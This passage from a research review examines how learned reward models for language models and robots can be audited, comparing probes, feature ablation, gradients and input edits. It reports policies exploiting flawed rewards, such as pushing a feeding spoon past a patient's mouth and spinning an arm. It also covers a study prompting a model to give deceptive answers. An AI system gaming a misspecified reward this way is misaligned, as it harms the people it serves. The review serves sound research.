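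Multiplying an activation by five adds four times its usual amount, so if the score responds linearly, the feature normally contributes about 1.04 / 4 = 0.26 points. If the rejected replies gained as much as the chosen ones, the edit wouldn't have changed which reply scored higher.

Most of the paper uses the features to select training data. Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the pairs in which the chosen reply was most clearly safer, reversed their labels and trained a new reward model. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on two parts of the RewardBench benchmark after they reversed 5% of labels.

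| How the reversed pairs were chosen | Safety (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reversed pairs | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Ratings from GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| The 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features worked better than any alternative for finding pairs that matter for safety and not for chat. But this doesn't show that the original reward model uses them to compute its score. The features were used only to choose which labels to reverse, and the damage came from training on the reversed labels. A feature that is active on safe replies but has no effect on the score could have selected the same pairs.

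### Removing features for formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested features by removing them. Many reward models score a reply higher when it uses Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. To find the features responsible, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 replies in Markdown and then delete the formatting marks without changing the words. Because both versions have the same words, differences in quality can't explain why a feature is more active on one of them.

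They used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the language model from which all six of their main reward models descend. They scored each feature by dividing its average difference in activation between the two versions by how much that difference varied. They then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero and replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

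The benchmark RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores a correct reply higher than an incorrect one. The correct reply usually has better formatting in the easy part, both replies have the same formatting in the normal part, and only the incorrect reply has Markdown in the hard part. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six reward models.

| Edit | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
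| None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten formatting features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average Markdown difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

Removing the ten features lowered accuracy where formatting favours the correct reply and raised it where formatting favours the incorrect one. Accuracy on the normal part hardly changed. A general disruption would have pulled all three accuracies towards 50%, so this pattern is good evidence that the reward models use formatting. A reward model built on Gemma, another family of language models, showed the same pattern.

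Sun and colleagues don't report the accuracy after reconstructing the hidden state without removing any features, or after removing ten random ones. Either control would be useful, since reconstruction at a single layer changed Skywork's scores by about 0.65 to 1.14 points on average even in the layers where it worked best. Their test of how many pairs the method needs can partly replace the missing controls. With fewer pairs, it picked different features for Skywork:

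| Pairs used to choose features | Features shared with the main set | Change on normal part (points) | Change on hard part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 | −4.6 | +0.8 |
| 100 | 6 of 10 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 500 (main set) | 10 of 10 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | −0.9 | +6.8 |

All four versions reconstruct hidden states, but only the last two greatly improve accuracy on the hard part. The gain therefore depends on which features the edit removes, although the four sets may also affect different layers.

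For the paper's main comparison, shown in the bottom row of the accuracy table, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between the Markdown and plain versions from every hidden state in each layer they edited, instead of removing features. Accuracy collapsed, and they conclude that debiasing requires a sparse autoencoder.

That conclusion is too strong because this method of subtraction is unusually crude. If the rest of the network were linear, subtracting the same vector from both replies would lower their scores equally and leave every preference unchanged. In practice, the hidden state also carries differences forward, so subtracting at several layers can remove the same difference more than once. Skywork's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the easy part and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the hard part, which suggests that the edit turned a preference for Markdown into a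 strong preference for plain text. Mean projection or LEACE would be a fairer comparison because they remove only the component along a direction.

Sun and colleagues also applied the features chosen for Skywork to the other reward models. These features reduced Tulu's accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy part and from 73.8% to 63.4% on the normal part, while features chosen for Tulu itself reduced it only to 86.4% and 73.6%. The same features can evidently matter much more to one reward model than to another, even when both derive from the same language model. The ten-point drop on the normal part also suggests that the Skywork features carry information useful to Tulu besides formatting.

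Most of the features that responded to formatting were in layers 1 to 3. One of them detects the double asterisks that mark bold text. Removing such a feature is almost the same as deleting the asterisks from the reply, so the experiment shows more clearly that the reward model rewards formatting than how its later layers turn formatting into a higher score.

The method may also work for politeness, but the evidence is much weaker. When Sun and colleagues added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong replies in 200 pairs, Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing features for politeness raised it to 66.0%. These changes are differences of nine and ten pairs. Sun and colleagues don't report how the edited model did on the original replies, so some of the recovery could be a general improvement unrelated to politeness.

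### Features that a probe points to

Two studies of ordinary language models compared rankings of features with the effects of editing them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond to factual statements with deceptive "True" or "False" answers. They used a probe to decode whether a statement was true from the hidden state at layer 20, and an autoencoder to split that state into features.

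The probe ranking ordered features by |v·dᵢ|, where v is the probe's weight vector, and the model ranking ordered them by the gradient of the difference between the scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though just 0.6 would be expected by chance. Removing features from both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number from the probe's list alone changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

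The difference was smaller in a more careful test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, removing the features from the probe's list alone changed 8.5%, and removing random features again changed 1.0%. The probe's features therefore affected the answers, but less than the shared ones did. The test's design also favored the shared features, because the gradient already estimates how strongly a feature affects the answer.

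Part of the problem with |v·dᵢ| is that it ignores how active a feature is. If a feature points along the probe's direction but is never active, removing it has no effect. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activations into account, the 16 features they selected changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features that aligned best with the probe.

The alignment score w·dᵢ in Nadaf's library has the same weakness. At the last layer of a reward model, w, unlike a probe's weights, is used by the model itself to compute its score. Even there, an auditor should multiply the alignment by the feature's activation and compare the result between replies before deciding that the feature matters.

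### Why discovery scores mispredict edits

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain why such rankings can fail in general. A discovery score is any measure of how a feature's activation varies with the model's behaviour across ordinary inputs, such as a correlation, a probe coefficient or the score s in SAFER.

From ordinary inputs, an auditor can learn how the output changes only along the directions in which those inputs vary. Suppose formality g equals quality q in every reply the auditor collects. The rewards 2q, 2g and q + g then fit the data equally well, but raising formality by one unit while holding quality fixed would change them by 0, 2 and 1 points. No statistic computed from those replies and their scores can therefore predict the effect of the edit. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which was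 relevant to their own experiments because each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, while the hidden states had far more dimensions.

An auditor with access to the model can avoid this problem by computing gradients, as in attribution patching. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with probe coefficients in four language models on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They chose the features with the largest probe coefficients, steered the model slightly along each one and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. The gradient predicted this change almost exactly. The median change was less than 1% of the change implied by the probe coefficient.

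In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

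When Guo and colleagues removed single features, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in score in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe's accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from chance because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features active only at earlier tokens. In three of the four models, it predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected features that had an effect by the gradient's estimate.

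Gradients are also less reliable for large changes. When Guo and colleagues added as much of a feature as its highest observed activation, gradients still predicted the direction of nearly all changes in the score. At five times that amount, the predictions were off by more than half for most features. This is also a reason to be cautious about the estimate of 0.26 points for feature 3389, which assumes the score responds linearly to a large increase.

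Reward models may behave differently from these language models, but the theoretical argument does not depend on a model predicting words. Researchers can still use discovery scores to help choose which features to test with the gradient estimates and patches described earlier.

### Rewards that add up labelled parts

Some developers build the reward from labelled parts to make clear which ones it uses. ArmoRM has 19 heads, which score a reply on different objectives such as honesty and safety. A separate network uses the prompt to give the heads weights that add up to one. ArmoRM then combines the weighted scores, with a correction for bias, into the final reward. SARM, a 2025 reward model that Sun and colleagues cite, builds its reward from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

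In a weighted sum, any part with a nonzero weight affects the total. If the honesty head has a weight of 0.3 for some prompt, raising its output by one point raises the reward by 0.3, ignoring the correction for bias. The auditor doesn't need an experiment to show that the head affects the reward. The weight may be close to zero for other prompts, so a head can matter for legal questions but not for poems.

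The head's label can still be wrong. Suppose raters scoring replies for honesty tended to give longer replies higher ratings, and the head learned to measure length. Its output would affect the reward as designed, and a probe might even decode honesty from it if honest replies in the test data were longer. But padding a reply would raise the "honesty" score, while replacing a true statement with a false one of the same length would not change it.

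Labels for autoencoder features can be wrong in the same way. In SteerRM, GPT-4o-mini described one of the formatting features as relating to data structures and functions in programming. Sun and colleagues examined the texts that activated it most and found that it responds to the marks for bold and italic text, which are common in writing about software. An auditor who trusted the description would conclude that the reward model favours programming content, and might remove the feature without realising that this also changes how the model scores a recipe with bold headings.

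## What is known about reward functions learned for robots and simulated agents?

Researchers who study reward functions for robots mostly check whether a network's representation contains the features people care about, or how the reward responds when the scene changes. They almost never edit activations. Simulated environments would suit such experiments well, because researchers write the true reward themselves and so know which features it depends on.

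### Decoding known features from an embedding

Bobu and colleagues, who train an embedding φ on people's similarity judgements before they train a reward, measure its agreement with human concepts by feature prediction error. They freeze φ and fit a linear regression that predicts a trajectory's true features φ\*(ξ) from φ(ξ), using 80% of the trajectories. The error is the mean squared difference, on the other 20%, between φ\*(ξ) and the prediction

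Aφ(ξ) + c,

where A and c are the fitted weights and constants. They did this in two simulated environments:

- GridRobot is a 5-by-5 grid with two obstacles and a laptop. A trajectory has nine positions and a final angle, which makes 19 numbers. The true features are the distances to the three objects and the size of the angle.
- JacoRobot is the robot arm described earlier, at a table with a person and a laptop. The four true features are the hand's height above the table, how upright it holds things, and its horizontal distances from the laptop and from the person.

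The embedding condenses each trajectory to six numbers in both environments.

Feature prediction error measures decodability, since the regression is a linear probe on a frozen network. It can't measure use, because no reward function exists yet when Bobu and colleagues compute it. The field has nevertheless adopted something close to it as a goal. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define the alignment between a robot's representation φ_R and a person's representation φ_H as

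−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R).

The first term is the error of the best linear map F from one representation to the other, and the second penalises large representations, to discourage irrelevant information. A robot that represented exactly the person's four features would have no error, but a reward function built on those features could still give the laptop a weight of zero.

With enough similarity judgements, SIRL's embedding predicted the features with lower error than every alternative in both environments. In GridRobot, one of those alternatives, an embedding with random weights, predicted the features better than an embedding trained on the preferences of 50 simulated users, who each contributed a fiftieth of the data.

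### What the accuracy of later rewards adds

Bobu and colleagues also measured test preference accuracy, the share of new trajectory pairs in which a reward network scores the user's preferred trajectory higher. They drew 20 simulated users at random, each with their own weights for the four features, trained a separate reward network for each user on top of the embedding, and averaged the accuracy over the users.

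If a user's reward is θ·φ\*(ξ) and feature prediction error is low, so that Aφ(ξ) + c predicts φ\*(ξ) well, then a linear function of the embedding with weights Aᵀθ gives nearly the right reward. Test preference accuracy shows whether a network trained on at most 190 comparisons finds such a function. SIRL also had the highest test preference accuracy once it had 1,000 similarity judgements.

High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show which features the reward network uses, because a shortcut can work on those pairs too. For example, if the arm usually passes close to the person and the laptop at the same time, the network could use the distance to the person instead of the distance to the laptop.

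Random embeddings often beat embeddings trained on preferences here too. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the spurious correlations mentioned earlier, and suggest that a wrong bias is worse than none. The embeddings trained on preferences may also have lost information. One baseline learned from a single user who weighted all four features equally, and a network can predict that user's choices from the sum of the features without representing each one separately. The comparison also somewhat favours the random embedding, because every embedding except SIRL's kept changing while the reward network trained.

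In a study with ten people and only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, SIRL's embedding predicted the features about twice as well as a random one. SIRL's rewards also predicted people's choices significantly better, including the choices of people who had contributed no similarity judgements. This gain was much smaller than in simulation.

### The right inputs and the wrong reward

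The clearest case of a learned reward function that misused information available in its input is in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). They trained small networks on 52,326 comparisons labelled with the true reward. The input included every feature the true reward depends on. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

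| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward (%) | Learned reward given to each policy (trained on learned / true reward) | Success of each policy (%) (trained on learned / true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10.0 / 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60.3 / 99.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1.3 / 97.0 |

The third column shows that the learned reward function scores the worse policy higher in every task. The policy therefore did what the reward function rewarded, which rules out a simple failure of reinforcement learning as the explanation.

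In Feeding, the input includes the spoon's front-to-back position relative to the mouth, y, which is negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the distance |y| grows, but the learned reward rises steadily with y. These are equivalent in front of the mouth, where −|y| = y and where nearly all the training trajectories stay. Behind the mouth, the true reward falls with distance while the learned reward keeps rising, so the policy pushes the spoon towards the patient's head and past it.

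This finding concerns input features. Tien and colleagues did not fit probes to the hidden layers, so it is unknown whether absolute distance was decodable there. Probing could easily have produced a false result. On trajectories that stay in front of the face, a linear probe would predict distance accurately from −y, and the auditor would conclude that the network represents distance when it represents only the signed difference.

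Reacher failed in a different way. Eight of its 13 inputs, including the joint speeds, have no effect on the true reward. Joint speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the learned reward rose slightly with it. Even a small weight can do damage if a policy can make the input very large, and this policy learned to fold the arm and spin it fast. The test pairs contained no such spinning, so they did not reveal the problem.

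Tien and colleagues found these dependencies with gradient saliency maps, which show how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly. They also retrained the reward function without the irrelevant inputs. This greatly improved the Reacher policy but didn't help in Feeding, where the misused input was a relevant one. Unlike erasure, retraining produces a new reward function and doesn't test the old one, so the evidence about the original network comes from the saliency maps.

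The Itch Scratching task shows that a network's input can contain information in a form the network doesn't learn to use. A scratch requires contact at a new point with limited force, and the input contained everything needed to determine whether one had happened. The policy still failed after Tien and colleagues added data, enlarged the network and removed the irrelevant inputs. It improved drastically when they added one input that indicated whether a scratch had happened.

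More comparisons did not reliably help. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, test accuracy on Reacher rose from 93.9% to 96.2% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward improved from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was an exception. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward either gave the policy trained on it no clear advantage over the better policy or ranked the better policy higher. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

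Chance can also determine which feature a reward function uses. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built grid tasks in which an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Agents in the training data usually stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success. On a task with lava to avoid, standard preference learning gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs. The variation came mostly from how often a run rewarded the wrong feature.

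### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

A saliency map suggests what a reward function responds to, but finding out how it responds takes a further test. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used both methods in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They fitted their networks directly to the true reward, without human feedback, which should have made the reward easier to learn.

In one grid environment, the goal is in the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent gets 1 point for reaching it. The reward network takes two images as input, one from before each move and one from after it. The true rule needs both, because the agent hides the goal when standing on it. The saliency map showed that the network responded almost only to the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a different rule, which gives 1 point whenever no goal is visible.

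They tested the guess with images that never occur in the environment. When they deleted the goal, the network gave about 1 point although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and the agent reached one of the two, the network gave about 0. Adding many extra goals produced a large negative reward, so the network was subtracting points for visible goals.

In the original environment, "the agent is on the goal" and "no goal is visible" are true of exactly the same moves. A probe for the first concept would therefore be perfectly accurate on a network that computes only the second, and more data from that environment would not show which of the two the network computes.

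For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the learned reward changed. Blurring the ball had the largest effect in Breakout, while blurring the score display had the largest effect in Seaquest. Seaquest's display changes at the moment a point is scored, so the network could detect points without understanding the game. Breakout updates its display one step too late for that. As expected from the blurring results, removing the display left the learned reward unchanged in Breakout and made it much noisier in Seaquest.

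Neither method predicted how policies would behave. In the grid with two permanent goals, the learned reward gave the wrong values everywhere, but policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, a policy trained on the learned reward earned 41% as much as one trained on the true reward when the display was present, and 58% as much when it was absent.

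One reason is that rewards for successive steps can cancel out. Suppose a reward function adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from state s to state s′, where Φ measures closeness to the goal and γ discounts later rewards. Over a whole episode, the discounted additions sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where T is the number of steps. The policy can't change the first state s₀, and Φ(s_T) is zero by convention when the episode ends. Closeness is then causally used at every step, yet it has no effect on which policy is best. An auditor who measures the change in reward for single steps would overstate its importance.

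Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore searched for the simplest reward that differs from the learned one only by such a term, and inspected that instead. The method recovered simple rewards that they had deliberately obscured. Rewards learned from preferences in a grid still looked noisy afterwards, which suggests that the noise was real error rather than a harmless term of this kind.

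### Reward functions that watch video

Newer reward functions for robots score camera images against a written instruction. Researchers have tested them by changing the scene or the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), for example, examines how paraphrasing the instruction changes the reward for the same behaviour.

Such a network can easily learn to rely on colour. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained rewards on simulated comparisons that favoured moving the larger of two cubes, which always had the same colour within a task. They then swapped the colours. When the task was to pull the larger cube, the accuracy of a standard reward function trained on images fell from 100% to 5.3%. A function that simply could not detect size would score about 50%, so 5.3% is strong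 evidence that this one relied on colour. A function given state variables instead of images was 86.7% accurate on the swapped scenes.

Hwang and colleagues' remedy uses the algebra of erasure during training. A language model turns the reason "the cube is larger" into a vector ψ, and the method splits each trajectory's embedding into a part along ψ and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part explain the preference and pushes the second to contribute equally to both trajectories' scores. When trained on four tasks at once, this method reached 98.0% accuracy on the swapped pulling task, compared with 58.7% for standard training on the same tasks. The swap shows that the new reward follows size much better, but it doesn't show that the part along ψ encodes size, because Hwang and colleagues changed the scene and did not edit the embedding directly.

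Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied Robometer, a reward model for robots, on the task of opening the middle drawer. Robometer scored successes above failures 85.0% of the time, but only 53.9% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Such failures made up about a sixth of all failures, so the overall figure mostly reflects easier comparisons, which Robometer must have got right about 91% of the time.

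A reward like this can increase both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The training method keeps the policy close to its starting point, more strongly when the parameter β is larger. In theory, training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is the outcome's reward, then rescales the frequencies to add up to one. Suppose successes, wrong-drawer failures and other failures start at 17%, 14% and 69%, with rewards of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20. With β = 0.5, they end at 28%, 22% and 50%.

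To remove the effect, Luo and colleagues re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, and had Robometer score the new images. The table shows the changes after training in simulation and how often the trained policies opened the wrong drawer on a physical robot. The untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials on the same robot.

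| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) | Wrong drawer on the physical robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 24.2 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 | 10.8 |
| True completion of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 | 10.0 |

The re-rendering is a well-controlled input edit because the robot's movements stay the same, so it is good evidence that Robometer rewards the visible movement of the wrong drawer. It does not show whether Robometer fails to encode which drawer the instruction names, or encodes it but gives it too little weight. In the second case, changing the last layers might be enough to fix the problem.

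### An experiment with known features

No published study seems to have erased or patched a concept inside a robot or vision-language reward function. Nadaf calls such work "almost non-existent" for reward models in general, and Nadaf's library covers only language. The closest work is on policies that turn images and instructions into actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) patches their activations, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) combines linear probes with tests that swap the camera view associated with each colour.

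SIRL's JacoRobot environment would be a good place to start, because its four features and the simulated users' weights are known:

1. Train one embedding and freeze it. Then train a reward network on it for each of several simulated users, some of whom care about the laptop and some of whom give it a weight of zero.
2. Move the laptop while the arm follows the same path, and score the trajectory again. This changes the distance to the laptop and leaves the other three features exactly as they were.
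3. Average the resulting changes in the embedding to get a direction p for laptop distance. Swap only the component along p between the two versions, and record the new score.
4. Do the same for height above the table, and use the regression from feature prediction error to check that each swap changes its own feature and no other.

The simulated users always choose the trajectory with the higher reward, so their choices depend on the ratios between their weights but not on the overall scale. The auditor should therefore check whether the ratio of the laptop's effect to table height's effect matches the ratio of the user's weights for them.

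Swaps along the directions for the other features are a better control here than swaps along random directions. In six dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.4 in absolute value, far larger than in a language model's hidden state, so a random edit would often change the laptop's encoding too. The reward network is also non-linear, so p may capture only part of the laptop's influence. Swapping the whole embedding has exactly the same effect as moving the laptop, so the auditor can compare the effect of swapping along p with that total.

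All the reward networks would share one frozen embedding, so laptop distance would be equally decodable for every user. If the swap had different effects for different users, the difference would have to come from how their reward networks use laptop distance. If the swap changed the score for a user who doesn't care about the laptop, that user's network would have learned to use laptop distance as a stand-in for something else, such as distance to the person.
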